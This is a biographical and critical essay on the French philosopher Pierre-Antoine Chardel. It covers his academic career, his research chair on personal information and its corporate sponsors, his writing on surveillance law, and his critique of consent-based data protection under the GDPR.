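# Pierre-Antoine Chardel: career and thought of a French philosopher of digital societies

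## Education, early philosophy and academic posts

Pierre-Antoine Chardel (born 1971) is a French philosopher and sociologist who writes about digital technology and its effects on identity, privacy and public life. His biography in the online journal Philosophy World Democracy, which runs to 2025, lists him as a professor at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School and a permanent researcher at the Laboratory of Political Anthropology. The laboratory is a joint unit of the CNRS, the French national research centre, and the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school for the social sciences. In his method, called socio-philosophy, he asks philosophical questions about meaning and values in settings that social scientists have described.

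Institut Mines-Télécom Business School is a management school in Évry-Courcouronnes, south of Paris. It belongs to a group whose other 12 members are engineering schools, according to Times Higher Education's *Institut Mines-Télécom Business School*. The business-school association AACSB, in *Institut Mines-Telecom Business School*, describes it as a public institution under the Ministry of Economy and Finance. It opened in 1979 as INT Management, became Telecom Business School (Télécom École de Management in French) in 2009 and took its present name in 2018. Biographies of Chardel from different years therefore give the same employer different names.

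Chardel's *CV in English* lists a master's in philosophy from the University of Paris Ouest Nanterre in 1995, another in history and civilisations in 1996, and a doctorate in philosophy and social sciences from EHESS and Laval University in Quebec in 2000. It also lists a *habilitation à diriger des recherches* in social sciences from Paris Descartes University in 2012, a French qualification above the doctorate that allows its holder to supervise doctoral students. According to Sciences Po médialab's *Pierre-Antoine Chardel*, the Conseil national des universités, which vets candidates for French university posts, has qualified him as a professor in philosophy, in sociology, and in epistemology with the history of science and technology.

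### The thesis on writing

Chardel's thesis (2001) is titled *Étude des enjeux ontologiques et éthiques de l'écriture dans le champ de l'herméneutique et de la déconstruction: M. Heidegger, H.G. Gadamer, E. Lévinas, J. Derrida* ("A study of the ontological and ethical stakes of writing in the field of hermeneutics and deconstruction"). The date on the Laval copy is one year later than the one in his CV, and may be the year of deposit. Heinz Wismann supervised the thesis at EHESS and Luc Langlois at Laval, where Chardel was also Langlois's assistant. Jacques Derrida, then teaching at EHESS, guided the first stages, and Chardel calls Derrida's advice and teaching decisive.

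Hermeneutics is the philosophical study of interpretation, first of texts and then of human action and experience. Hans-Georg Gadamer, its leading figure in the later twentieth century, modelled understanding on dialogue. A reader comes to a text with expectations and revises them while reading. Deconstruction is Derrida's way of reading texts to show that they have no single fixed meaning and that their signs keep referring to further signs.

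Chardel asks whether Heidegger and Gadamer deserve the severe criticism that other thinkers have directed at ontology, the branch of philosophy that deals with being. Emmanuel Levinas held that a philosophy of being ends by absorbing other people into one's own categories, or in his terms reduces "the other" to "the same". Derrida shared this suspicion but pursued it differently, and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu found a concealed politics in ontology. Chardel answers the question through the theme of writing.

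Chardel argues that nobody is quite alone when writing, because writing turns private thought into public signs and so brings in something other than the self. Self and other are already interlaced in the act, and neither has to exclude the other. A writer can therefore attend to being, as Heidegger and Gadamer do, and still make room for other people. Chardel adds that a person may need to be someone, and to keep some share of identity, to welcome a stranger at all. By "ethics" he means attention to others. He takes this from Paul Ricoeur's definition of ethics as the aim of a good life with and for others in just institutions, but keeps only "with and for others".

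Chardel reports a warning that the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois gave in 1979 against conflating the two schools. "Writing" in Derrida's radical sense is the common root of speech and script, and it implies absence. For Gadamer, writing leads to reading, a dialogue in which the text keeps some unity of meaning however often readers return to it. If the word has two senses, a reconciliation that rests on it may be only verbal. Chardel replies that Hottois reduces deconstruction to a calculated destruction of meaning, and that both thinkers reject the idea of a pure identity or a single, fully present sense. He could also point to Jean Greisch, who in 1977 had found the two schools surprisingly close because both treat interpretation as a kind of play. These replies only partly meet the objection, since two philosophers can reject the same idea for different reasons, and Gadamer keeps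 a unity of meaning that Derrida gives up. Chardel grants that some experiences of writing cannot be reduced to one another.

The thesis has no chapter on technology, but in his later work Chardel kept its concern with what happens to people when others fix their identities for them.

### From continental philosophy to technology

Chardel's next books were collective volumes that he co-edited. While he was writing his thesis, the philosopher Manola Antonioli had invited him to speak at her seminar at the Collège international de philosophie in Paris. He edited *Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari et le politique* with her and Hervé Regnauld. The book is about the political thought of the philosopher Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Guattari, who wrote *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) and *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) together. Liane Mozère, in her *Introduction* (2007) to a journal issue on the two men, links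 the book to a January 2005 conference at the University of Paris VIII, where Deleuze had taught. She considers the conference the first in France on their joint work, and notes that French scholars had held many meetings on Deleuze alone and had set Guattari aside as "non-philosophical". Mozère dates the book to 2007, but the record of Paul Patton's chapter, *Deleuze et la démocratie* (2006), and La Vie des idées' *Manola Antonioli* both date it to 2006.

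Deleuze and Guattari gave Chardel's generation a way to talk about the self without starting from an isolated individual. In Mozère's summary of their thought, politics also happens below the level of major institutions, and social life produces subjectivity. Chardel calls this subjectivation, the process by which a person becomes a self through relations with others, institutions and techniques. A philosopher who understands the self this way therefore has to study techniques as well.

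Chardel turned directly to technology in *Phénoménologie et technique(s)* (2008), which he edited with Pierre-Étienne Schmit. Phenomenology is the philosophical description of experience as people live it. Chardel and Schmit start from people's close bond with techniques and from what happens to people through them. According to the publisher's description, the volume does not seek to impose a phenomenological doctrine on technology. The editors accept that techniques alter the human experience of time and space. They ask whether techniques inevitably express a will to power and whether they uproot or dehumanise their users, or whether they enrich perception by making visible what the eye could not see before. A microscope or a medical scan would support the second view. The editors leave both possibilities open, and Chardel has largely kept to that position, criticising particular uses of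 technology more than technology as such.

The first of these books that he wrote himself, *Zygmunt Bauman. Les illusions perdues de la modernité* (2013), is about the Polish-born sociologist (1925–2017) who became famous for the idea of "liquid modernity". Bauman starts from the claim that modern societies have always been chiefly occupied with dissolving inherited arrangements, or "melting the solids". The phrase comes from *Liquid Modernity* (2000) and opens the *Introduction* (2026) to a volume on him. Earlier reformers dissolved old institutions to build firmer ones, such as the nation state or the lifelong career. In the liquid phase, nothing firm replaces what is dissolved. Jobs, bonds and identities stay provisional, and each person has to keep adapting, mostly as a consumer and mostly alone.

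Bauman's diagnosis resembles what French writers call hypermodernity, the condition of present societies in which speed, constant connection and pressure to manage oneself shape individual lives. In *Penser la formation des adultes avec Zygmunt Bauman*, Roelens (2022) discusses Bauman's idea of liquid society alongside "hypermodern individualism". Chardel's later descriptions of people online draw heavily on this picture of a self with no settled form.

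They may also inherit its faults. In *Bauman and contemporary sociology*, Rattansi (2017) argues that Bauman is Eurocentric, neglects gender and shows too little awareness of the racism that Europe's non-white minorities face. If Rattansi is right, Bauman treated a particular sort of European as the universal "individual" of liquid modernity. The criticism matters to anyone who uses the idea to describe digital life in general, because a network that gives one person more ways to present himself may expose another to closer policing or abuse.

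### Socio-philosophy

Chardel explained his method in a 2018 interview, *Sociology and philosophy combine to offer a better understanding*, in I'MTech, the institute's magazine. He says that artificial intelligence raises different issues in a chatbot than in a personal assistance robot, and that people in different countries perceive it differently. He adds that a technology's economic, political and industrial context also matters, and that sociology's task is to identify this context through field studies.

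The philosophical question is what kind of life such arrangements produce in the medium and long term. This includes whether a technology opens up new "horizons of meaning", whether it enriches or weakens life in common, and what future people hope for from a technological society. Survey data cannot settle these questions, because the answers depend on what is worth wanting. But a philosopher who skips the fieldwork may judge a technology on a mistaken idea of how people use it.

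Chardel gives the example of burn-out, which he reads as a symptom of a world that keeps people constantly mobilised and short of time. He thinks uncritical use of digital communication makes it worse, because human attention, like a natural resource, can run out. He then asks how, in practice, to care for people amid so many interactions. His reading is plausible, but it mixes a causal claim with a moral one. Establishing whether digital communication adds to burn-out, and for which workers, requires measurement, and he cites none in the interview.

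Fieldwork can also challenge the philosopher's own concepts. Chardel recalls Michel Foucault's remark that modern man has become a "confessing animal", and extends it to societies in which devices can track nearly everything people do, with their willing participation. The right to secrecy must then be rethought, since the older notion was based on the assumption that people wanted to keep their secrets. He also thinks that people no longer build an identity on stable criteria, but draw on possibilities that online networks multiply. Meanwhile, digital systems retain information for a long time, which tends to fix the image that others have of a person. In asking "Are we reducible to our digital traces?", he applies the concern of his thesis to new material.

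Chardel gives two examples of why cultural setting matters. He says people in the former East Germany treat privacy very differently from North Americans, because North America has not lived under totalitarian regimes. Robots are also received differently in Japan than in the West, he says, because Buddhist and Shinto traditions allow that objects can have a soul. He concludes that Western thinkers are still too ethnocentric about technology and should learn to see it from other cultures' perspectives.

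Claims of this kind need field evidence, but Chardel offers only a fact of political history in the German case and a fact of religious tradition in the Japanese one. He has no surveys, interviews or observations to connect either fact to what people now think or do. East Germans differ from North Americans in their laws and welfare institutions as well as in their memory of the secret police, and any of these could explain a difference in attitudes. A fairer test would compare them with West Germans of the same age, and then with easterners born after 1990. Japanese attitudes to robots might owe as much to industrial policy, an ageing population or popular comics as to Shinto. A researcher would have to check whether Japanese people who hold Shinto beliefs welcome robots more than those who do not. The argument is also meant to correct ethnocentrism, yet it attributes a single attitude to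 all of Japan.

A short magazine interview can't be expected to include a data set, and the contrasts work well enough as hypotheses. But the objection is stronger against Chardel than against a philosopher who made no claim on sociology, because he makes field studies half of the method. His general point that settings matter does not depend on the two examples. A chatbot and a care robot clearly raise different problems, whatever the Japanese believe about souls. Sociological research is needed to show that a particular setting has a particular effect.

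### Posts and publications

Chardel had probably joined the business school by about 2010, though his CV gives no date. The CNRS directory entry *Chardel* lists him at Institut Télécom and as responsible for work in 2010 on the ethics and politics of coexistence in the information society. Éditions Loco, in *Pierre-Antoine Chardel*, later listed him as professor of social philosophy and ethics at Télécom École de Management and head of its ethics research team, now ETHOS. His CV gives his title as Full Professor of Social Sciences and Ethics.

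Outside the school, he taught in a master's programme on contemporary societies at the University of Paris from 2011 to 2019, according to Sciences Po médialab. He has also taught at the engineering school Télécom SudParis. His CV also lists teaching at the Paris programmes of New York University and Stanford, and at the school of art and design in Reims. Philosophy World Democracy lists him as director of a doctoral seminar on research ethics at the University of Paris-Saclay.

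After the Bauman book, he continued to write and edit. He edited *Écologies sociales* with Bernard Reber, *Espaces publics et reconstruction du politique* with Brigitte Frelat-Kahn and Jan Spurk, and *Datalogie*, on the design of data, with Olaf Avenati.

| Year | Degree or post | Main books |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Master's in philosophy, Paris Ouest Nanterre | |
| 1996 | Master's in history and civilisations | |
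| 2000 | Doctorate, EHESS and Laval University | |
| 2006 | | *Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari et le politique* |
| 2008 | | *Phénoménologie et technique(s)* |
| c. 2010 | At Institut Télécom | |
| 2011–2019 | Teaching, University of Paris | |
| 2012 | Habilitation, Paris Descartes | |
| 2013 | Co-founder of the Chair "Values and Policies of Personal Information" | *Zygmunt Bauman. Les illusions perdues de la modernité* |
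| 2014 | | *Politiques sécuritaires et surveillance numérique*; *Écologies sociales* |
| 2015 | | *Espaces publics et reconstruction du politique* |
| 2016 | | *Datalogie* |
| 2017 | Co-director of an EHESS seminar on socio-philosophy | |
| 2019 | | *Transition industrielle et organisations émergentes* |
| 2020 | | *L'empire du signal* |
| 2022 | | *Socio-philosophie des technologies numériques*; *Corps connectés* |
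| 2025 | | *Vertigineux réseaux* |

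## Research groups, the personal information chair and work abroad

Socio-philosophy depends on field studies, so it is hard to practise alone. Since the early 2010s, Chardel has worked in groups of philosophers, lawyers, economists, computer scientists, sociologists and management scholars. The groups put him in contact with regulators and companies, and some of the companies paid for the research.

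### ETOS and the ethics of organisations

At the business school, Chardel led a team called ETOS, for "Ethics, Technologies, Organisations, Society". It existed by the autumn of 2014, when it helped to run a seminar at the Sorbonne. In his CV, Chardel calls it ETHOS, with "Humans" added. He must have written the CV between 2018, when the school was renamed, and 2020, when a book he lists as forthcoming came out. His more recent biography in Philosophy World Democracy does not mention the team. He may have stopped leading it, but the omission does not show that the school closed it.

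The programme for LASCO's May 2016 study day, *Création de sens et agir collectif à l'ère numérique* (2016), lists three other members of the group: Thibault de Swarte, a management scholar; Armen Khatchatourov, an engineer and philosopher of technology; and Gabriel Périès, a political scientist. Khatchatourov and Périès later worked with Chardel on *Digital Identities in Tension* (2019), a book about autonomy and control.

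The organisers of the study day asked what view of the world lies behind "smart" companies and "smart cities". They took up a 1941 claim by Herbert Marcuse, the German-American critical theorist, that the more convenience technology guarantees, the less people question its meaning, its values or its effect on social ties. There is evidence against this claim. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 after years of public argument, while online services were becoming more convenient.

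Chardel's writing on organisations belongs to the same line of work. The German national library TIB lists his chapter on the "flexible organisation" and its "deterritorialisation" in *Transition industrielle et organisations émergentes* (2019). Deleuze and Guattari used that word for practices becoming detached from the places and arrangements that held them. In a company, it could describe moving production abroad or employing people on short contracts. In 2020 Chardel gave a paper on the ethical contradictions of the flexible company and the virtues of "reterritorialisation".

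The idea has a practical counterpart in I'MTech's *Towards a moral code in reindustrialization*, an interview with Chardel about rebuilding industry in France. The interview starts from the need for more ethical, more sustainable and more locally rooted industrial models, and covers responsibility, digital technology and the role of local authorities. But local roots do not make a factory ethical, since a plant that returns to France may pollute the town it brings work to and may take work from people in the country it leaves. An ethics of reindustrialisation also has to weigh the interests of the people in that country, and an appeal to local roots offers no way to do this.

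### How the Chair works

Chardel's longest collaboration with companies is the research chair "Values and Policies of Personal Information" (Chaire Valeurs et Politiques des Informations Personnelles), a programme that outside sponsors fund for a fixed term. According to the Chair's *Dossier de presse* (2021), Institut Mines-Télécom created it on 9 March 2013 and each company signs up for three years. The inauguration followed on 9 April. The legal scholar Claire Levallois-Barth coordinates the Chair, which she founded with the computer scientist Maryline Laurent, the economist Patrick Waelbroeck, Chardel, and Ivan Meseguer, who handles the institute's European affairs.

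Each discipline has its own task. Levallois-Barth asks which rules suit technologies that cross borders and keep changing, and how companies can comply with those rules at every stage from collecting data to passing it on. Laurent designs tools that help organisations comply and help auditors check that they do. She wants each piece of data to carry the information needed to manage it, so that a medical record would keep its restrictions when a hospital sent it elsewhere. Waelbroeck uses interviews, experiments and statistics to model what people choose to disclose, to whom and in what setting. He notes that such models could also improve recommendation tools, so the findings may help companies that want data as well as people who want privacy.

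Chardel contributes the philosophy. In the press kit he ranks trust first among the values at stake, because people need it to act freely and to find meaning in their dealings with others. He writes that people can move and speak with great freedom, but that others may capture and exploit their traces at any time. He thinks users are too little aware of this because they approach technical progress as consumers, and he calls education about the risk very poor or non-existent. He wants people to gain a much wider command of the systems they use, and for that researchers would have to study both the systems and the feelings and shared images behind people's habits.

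The Chair's own meetings cast doubt on the part about awareness. The organisers of a January 2014 debate with the sociologist Dominique Cardon and the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia assumed that users often know about surveillance and submit to it anyway. If so, education would change little, and researchers would have to explain why informed people still submit. Field evidence could help show whether the organisers were right. The Chair and the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie surveyed more than 2,000 people in March 2017 about how they manage their personal data, and ran a second survey in May 2019, a year after the GDPR took effect.

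### Digital identities and signs of trust

The Chair published its first handbook, *Identités numériques*, in March 2016. The Chair's bilingual brochure, *Values and Policies of Personal Information Research Chair*, describes the handbook as a 140-page guide for citizens, companies and public authorities. It covers digital identity, meaning the accounts, credentials, traces and profiles that computer systems use to recognise or describe a person. The contributors examine how France and other EU countries plan to manage identities across a whole society.

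Such schemes can make identification more secure and paperwork simpler. They can also expose parts of a person's life that she had kept separate, which increases the risk of discrimination. For example, someone who used one login for a bank, a clinic and a political forum would make it easier for others to connect the three. Chardel wrote the handbook's conclusion. Levallois-Barth later argued for a legal right to multiple digital identities in a December 2020 article, which the Chair's English presentation summarises.

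The second volume, *Signs of Trust* (March 2018), is about labels that certify how a company handles personal data. The contributors approach trust through law, computer science, economics and philosophy. They suggest that digital commerce lacks the strong social ties on which trust used to rest, and that consumers may be unable to judge a digital product even after using it, since they cannot see, for example, what an app does with their contacts.

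A label could tell her, if she trusts whoever awards it. She then has to trust the certifier rather than the seller, so the volume also discusses the role of the state. The contributors also ask whether too many labels would make people stop thinking critically. This worry fits Chardel's view that users should understand their technical surroundings, though few people have time to inspect every service.

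### Who pays for the Chair

Companies with a direct interest in personal data fund this work. The press kit lists IN Groupe (the state-owned printer of French identity documents), the bank BNP Paribas and the telecoms operator Orange as founding sponsors. The software company Dassault Systèmes was an associate sponsor. The cloud provider Clever Cloud joined in May 2024, according to the Chair's *Clever Cloud* (2024). BNP Paribas and Dassault Systèmes no longer appear in the list of partners on the Chair's website.

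The French data protection authority, the CNIL, takes part as a "qualified partner" and shares its expertise. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, says in the press kit that a regulator cannot work alone and needs researchers to help it understand and anticipate change.

The funding raises the question of whether researchers can freely criticise uses of data from which their sponsors profit. In the press kit, BNP Paribas openly describes customer data as a "double opportunity", partly because the bank could offer retailers an aggregate picture of how their own customers behave. In its 2025 brochure for partners, the Chair offers sponsors a part in defining case studies, privileged access to results, a stronger brand image and tax relief at 60%. Sponsors have also helped run the Chair. In November 2020 Romain Galesne-Fontaine of IN Groupe, who then chaired its steering committee, introduced a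 meeting on facial recognition and digital identity, a subject close to his company's business.

Neither the press kit nor the brochure contains a statement on the researchers' independence, but the Chair's record suggests that sponsors have not kept criticism out. In June 2014 it invited Benjamin Sonntag, co-founder of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, to discuss how citizens could take back their data. The handbook on identities warns of discrimination, although executives from IN Groupe's predecessor and BNP Paribas spoke at its presentation.

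The sponsors could still influence the work when the team chooses its subjects. The research themes for 2025 include "privacy as a business model" and the European digital identity wallet, an app in which citizens will store identity cards, licences and diplomas. Both topics are useful to the sponsors, but the wallet will affect every EU citizen, so a good researcher might have chosen it anyway. The Chair could answer the question better by publishing its agreements, especially any terms on who selects topics and who can delay a publication.

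The Chair's *Research Team* page lists Chardel as a co-host. The page is undated but probably later than the September 2021 press kit, because it places Levallois-Barth at IMT Atlantique, while the press kit places her at Télécom Paris. The 2025 brochure includes philosophy among the Chair's disciplines but names only Levallois-Barth, and Chardel's recent biography does not mention the Chair. It is unclear how active he still is in it.

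### LASCO and the seminars

Chardel also helped found LASCO, a laboratory for the "meaning and understanding of the contemporary world". According to AERES (2014), the agency that then evaluated French research units, Paris Descartes University lost a research centre on meaning, ethics and society in 2013, and several of its former members joined researchers from Institut Mines-Télécom to form the laboratory. The two institutions signed an agreement on 20 January 2014. The sociologist Jan Spurk became director and Chardel his deputy. They expected the laboratory to have 24 members by 2015, working on technology and ethics, the body and health, public spaces and mass media, and signs and representations.

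A committee led by the philosopher Stéphane Haber visited the laboratory in April 2014. It judged the project solid and ambitious and found the doctoral students enthusiastic, but it found the laboratory's general direction rather loose and its presentations too abstract. On the theme closest to Chardel's work, the committee saw little point in simply studying what technology does to the self and to social life, since many researchers in France and abroad were already doing so. It asked for bolder hypotheses, better-defined field sites and a clearer role for philosophy.

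Spurk replied in June that the laboratory was only months old, so the committee had assessed a plan, and that the field sites existed. He cited work on personal data and surveillance. He also argued that "instrumental reason" connected the laboratory's varied subjects. Critical theorists use this term for reasoning about efficient means without examining the ends. Spurk added that its many forms often hide how widespread it is.

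His first two points are reasonable, but the appeal to instrumental reason does not meet the request for sharper hypotheses. If researchers treat obvious cases as evidence for the idea and explain less obvious ones as hidden forms of it, no finding could count against it. The committee's criticism also applies to socio-philosophy, because a philosopher who works with social scientists needs questions that their fieldwork could answer in more than one way.

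The laboratory devoted its next public seminar to critique. Haber spoke in January 2015 on the digital revolution and alienation, according to the programme, LASCO's *Crises et critique* (2015). Valérie Charolles, a philosopher and magistrate, spoke the following month on surveillance and the border between public and private space. She and Chardel have run a seminar at EHESS on the "socio-philosophy of the present time" since October 2017, according to Sciences Po médialab.

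The sessions bring in people from outside philosophy. In November 2020, a scholar of public law and a security expert spoke on surveillance and liberties in a crisis. Chardel and Charolles discussed their work with the jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty on StopCovid, the French contact-tracing app. Mark Hunyadi, a philosopher at the Catholic University of Louvain and an associate of the Chair, was one of the speakers at a June 2021 session on trust and distrust. He had just published a general theory of trust.

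By 2016 the institute was calling the laboratory LASCO IdeaLab, and Chardel's CV lists him as its scientific coordinator. His recent biography omits this role but includes the EHESS seminar and the Paris-Saclay seminar "Éthique en recherche".

### Visiting posts and eco-ethics

Chardel's CV lists four stays or invitations abroad. He was a visiting scholar in French studies at New York University in 2008–2009 and a visiting professor at the Federal University of Pará in Belém, Brazil, in November 2014. In January 2016 he was a visiting scholar in philosophy at Villanova University in the United States. That October he was an invited speaker at Aarhus University's Centre for Ethics and Law, on its Copenhagen campus.

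The visit to Villanova has the clearest institutional link. LASCO's *Graduate Summer Program* describes the Critical Theory Workshop, which the Villanova philosopher Gabriel Rockhill founded in 2008 and holds in Paris every summer. LASCO IdeaLab is a partner, and Chardel sits on the advisory board. The other visits are less clearly connected to his publications. TIB lists a 2016 piece on the French intelligence act and its "resonances" with the USA Patriot Act, and Portuguese texts on communication from 2018 and 2021. These show that he wrote about American law and had Portuguese-speaking readers, but he may have written them independently of the visits.

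His work with the Tomonobu Imamichi Institute for Eco-Ethica in Tokyo is better documented in print. Imamichi, a Japanese philosopher, used "eco-ethics" to mean an ethics of the whole setting people live in, including technology as well as nature. Chardel's CV lists him as vice-president of the international research programme. He published in its journal, *Eco-ethica*, in 2016 on communication that loses living speech, and in 2023 on what aesthetics can contribute to ethics in a digital society. The Portuguese version of the 2016 text is subtitled "a reading of Emmanuel Levinas". Chardel had urged Western thinkers to learn from other cultures' views of technology, but in this text for a Japanese programme he drew on a French philosopher.

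Eco-ethics also connects this work with EDEN ARTECH ("Ethics and Durability for an Ecology of Nature through Arts and TECHnologies"), a European research project. In a 2020 paper on the project, Chardel proposed combining the arts with technology to encourage a different understanding of human beings and a renewed dialogue with nature. He presented the project again in 2022. TIB's list includes these talks but no study of whether such artworks change how audiences think about nature or technology.

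## Surveillance, digital identity and the limits of consent

In 2009, four years before the Chair opened, Chardel and Gabriel Rockhill edited *Technologies de contrôle dans la mondialisation*, a volume on the political, ethical and aesthetic stakes of control technologies. In his chapter, *Du panoptisme au Ban-optisme*, the political scientist Didier Bigo separates two pictures of surveillance that people often confuse. George Orwell imagined an anonymous Big Brother who actually controls the population. Foucault's "panopticon", named after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, refers to many small powers that keep meeting resistance. Bigo's own term, "ban-opticon", describes a regime that singles out certain groups, such as migrants, for exclusion and leaves most people alone.

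Chardel's next collection on the subject, *Politiques sécuritaires et surveillance numérique* (2014), includes contributions from Bauman, Ganascia and Périès. Its central claim is that people who accept more and more surveillance for the sake of security neglect their own need for trust, autonomy and freedom. The closing question on the back cover, why they neglect it on such a scale, assumes that they do. But someone who accepts cameras in a station after a bombing may have weighed safety against privacy and chosen safety.

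### The French Intelligence Act

*The French Intelligence Act* (2016), by Chardel, Robert Harvey and Hélène Volat, compares France's surveillance law of July 2015 with the USA PATRIOT Act. Harvey and Volat, of Stony Brook University in New York, had written a book on the American law. France adopted its law six months after the attacks on *Charlie Hebdo* and a kosher supermarket, and Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks of 11 September 2001. The French act allows the Prime Minister to order telecoms operators and internet providers to run algorithms, known as "black boxes", that search connection data for patterns suggesting a terrorist threat. The authorities may lift a person's anonymity only when the algorithms find such a pattern.

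The three authors grant that the two countries have different histories and that the French law reflects the technology of 2015, but they find deep similarities in the legislators' haste and the public's acceptance. They object that the French law's purposes include preventing "collective violence", which a government could stretch to cover ordinary protest, and that the Prime Minister decides while judges only advise. They also doubt that software can detect every plot, since planning an attack may leave no trace. They found it ironic that an American appeals court ruled the National Security Agency's mass collection of telephone records illegal in May 2015, as French deputies were passing the bill.

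Their evidence on public acceptance is weaker. They cite an April 2015 poll in which 63% of French respondents favoured the bill and 72% had never heard of it or did not understand it. They interpret these figures as docility, but people who do not understand a bill have hardly accepted the surveillance it allows. They also write that there was almost no resistance, even though they list protests by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a magistrates' union and several other bodies.

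In an article also titled *The French Intelligence Act*, the jurist Wanda Mastor (2017) rejects the comparison, arguing that the law is not a clone of the PATRIOT Act and that its critics confuse mass surveillance with bulk collection. In her account, black boxes sift everyone's traffic to find a few suspects. The distinction will not reassure everyone, because the state still has to process the data of people it does not suspect. She reports the objection that such sifting yields too many false suspects, such as a researcher who visits suspicious websites for her work.

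Mastor nonetheless shares one of Chardel's main worries, that the law's purposes are too vague. The act lists seven groups of purposes, including France's major economic, industrial and scientific interests, and she would have limited it to terrorism. She points to the American experience, where, according to civil liberties groups, a loose definition of "domestic terrorism" allowed the FBI to use its powers in other cases. This objection holds even if the French law is quite unlike the American one. She also wanted to involve a specialised judge, because an independent authority can only give an opinion.

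Chardel was also interested in surveillance to which people contribute. In *Réseaux sociaux* (2017) he recalls a poster from the protests against EDVIGE, a police intelligence file that the French government created in 2008 and then withdrew. The poster teased the protesters for shouting about EDVIGE while they were all on Facebook. In 2022 he published a text on social credit, the rating of people or firms by their conduct, which is best known from China. TIB gives its subtitle as a question about "soft power", which usually means influence by attraction. The term fits systems that reward good conduct, but Chinese authorities also use coercion, such as barring people who defy court judgments from buying plane tickets.

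### Digital Identities in Tension

*Digital Identities in Tension* (Khatchatourov, Chardel and colleagues, 2019) examines whether people who help to build the files that others keep on them have really agreed to do so. Chardel wrote the 22-page opening chapter and Khatchatourov wrote the second, which is just over 100 pages long, so the detailed case against relying on consent is mostly Khatchatourov's. Périès added a chapter on "smart cities", and the book closes with an interview in which Chardel and Khatchatourov question Andrew Feenberg, a critical theorist of technology who teaches in Canada.

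Chardel's chapter is about identity. According to Bernard Reber's preface to the French edition, *Les identités numériques en tension*, Chardel argues that users cannot immediately understand complex technical surroundings, and that the tools that free people can also constrain them. He again denies that a person can be reduced to digital traces. A system can recognise a body by its biological features, but a person keeps changing and rebuilds an identity partly by forgetting. He therefore concludes that people need a certain right to opacity.

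Khatchatourov starts from Deleuze's idea of "societies of control". Discipline works inside closed places such as schools, factories and prisons, whereas control applies everywhere and adjusts to what people do. He compares two extreme cases. In big data, companies gather and combine the traces people leave, with almost no initiative from them. In the "quantified self", people choose to measure their own sleep, steps or heart rate and appear to have the most control, though Khatchatourov thinks much of it is an illusion.

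He calls the result "modulated autonomy". A person's freedom to decide grows or shrinks as laws and commercial terms change, and someone else usually changes them. He extends this criticism to some legal rights, such as the GDPR's right to data portability, which lets people take their data from one service to another. This is convenient and looks like more control, but it also makes it easier for more companies to exchange the data.

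Feenberg is less gloomy, as his interview's title suggests: "Wait a minute, dystopia has not arrived yet?" He sees the society of control as continuing, by new means, the conformity that Marcuse described. He also looks for emancipation in the social movements of recent decades, and the interview is about people's ability to act together. Individual consent leaves little room for collective action, since each user faces the company alone.

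### The case against the consent model

The consent model relies on each person agreeing to, and controlling, the use of their data. It assumes that people are already fully formed, know what they want, and need only clear information to choose. The related article *The ethical challenges of digital identity* (2019), which TIB lists among Chardel's publications, grants that the GDPR made Europe an example in data protection but warns against letting this success end the discussion of identity. By the time a website asks for permission, other digital systems have already helped to form the person who consents, influencing what she likes and what she finds normal to reveal.

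Consent also fails for practical reasons. In the *Conclusion* to the Chair's 2016 handbook on identities, Khatchatourov, Levallois-Barth and Chardel note that users sometimes have no choice but to accept, and that in other cases deciding takes far too much mental effort. Many connected sensors have no screen on which to ask for consent. The French human rights commission (CNCDH) also treated the fragility of consent as a separate problem in *Protection de la vie privée à l'ère numérique* (2018).

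The last part of the argument is that each request for consent puts the user in the position of managing her own visibility, weighing what she will lose and gain from a disclosure. Khatchatourov thinks this misrepresents privacy. He follows the psychologist Irwin Altman and the philosopher George Herbert Mead in holding that people negotiate the limits of private life with one another. On this view, privacy has a social value that no individual can simply trade away.

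Suppose a supermarket installs cameras that recognise returning customers, and puts up a sign saying that anyone who enters agrees to this. A customer who needs food can hardly refuse if every shop nearby does the same. She also can't see whether the system compares her face with a list of suspected thieves or with her past purchases. The owner could improve matters by recognising only customers who sign up in exchange for a faster checkout, but the cameras would still have to scan every face at the door to find them, including the faces of people who hadn't agreed. Each customer would also have to judge whether a faster checkout was worth being recognised.

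On its own, the argument about the unfinished self would also discredit kinds of consent that we accept. Families, schools and languages form people too, and we still respect people's consent to marriage or surgery. Discrediting consent online requires showing that the party asking for it has shaped the person's wishes for its own benefit. This is plausible for a social network that depends on users' disclosures, but much less so for a dentist's booking page.

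Survey evidence supports the practical objection. In I'MTech's *Trust and identity in the digital world*, Khatchatourov reports that about 43% of respondents in the Chair's survey with Médiamétrie were resigned to giving up their data. Joseph Turow's 2015 American study found 58%. These people disclose information because they think it unavoidable, not because they expect a good bargain. But the same result counts against the claim that consent trains people to calculate. Someone who clicks "accept" out of resignation has stopped calculating, so consent banners may instead make people feel helpless.

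### What the GDPR requires without consent

Defenders of European data law can reply that consent is only a small part of it. Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. The others include a contract, a legal obligation, a public task and the organisation's "legitimate interests". Whichever ground it uses, including consent, an organisation must state its purposes, collect only the data it needs for them, delete the data afterwards and be able to prove that it has complied.

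The region around Marseille and Nice planned to test facial recognition at the gates of two secondary schools, with pupils who had agreed to take part. In October 2019 the CNIL objected that the schools could control entry by less intrusive means, such as badges. This objection applied whether or not the pupils consented. An administrative court annulled the plan in February 2020, partly because pupils under a school's authority could not consent freely.

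The authors know these rules and approve of them. In the 2016 handbook they welcome the stricter definition of consent and the requirement that companies show they obtained it. Khatchatourov tells I'MTech that the GDPR is "most welcome", and in *La question des identités numériques à l'ère du RGPD* he calls it a major advance but thinks it would be a pity to stop there. The criticism of consent is therefore too narrow as an account of European law in general. It applies best to services such as social networks and advertising, where companies use consent to justify extensive tracking.

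The reply leaves part of the argument about identity unanswered. Even a video service that states its purpose and collects only the data it needs for recommendations can change what a teenager watches and admires. But this objection is about how lawful services affect people, and knowing whether users consented does not settle it. Researchers would have to measure how strong the influence is and whom it harms.

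In November 2025 the European Commission accepted part of the practical criticism. It proposed that people be able to refuse tracking with a single click, that sites then wait six months before asking again, and that browsers be able to pass on a person's choices automatically. This would spare users many decisions. The same package contained a narrower definition of personal data, under which some information would fall outside the GDPR for a company that could not itself identify the person. This change would weaken the company duties that give the defenders' reply its strength.

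### Pseudonyms, opacity and secrecy

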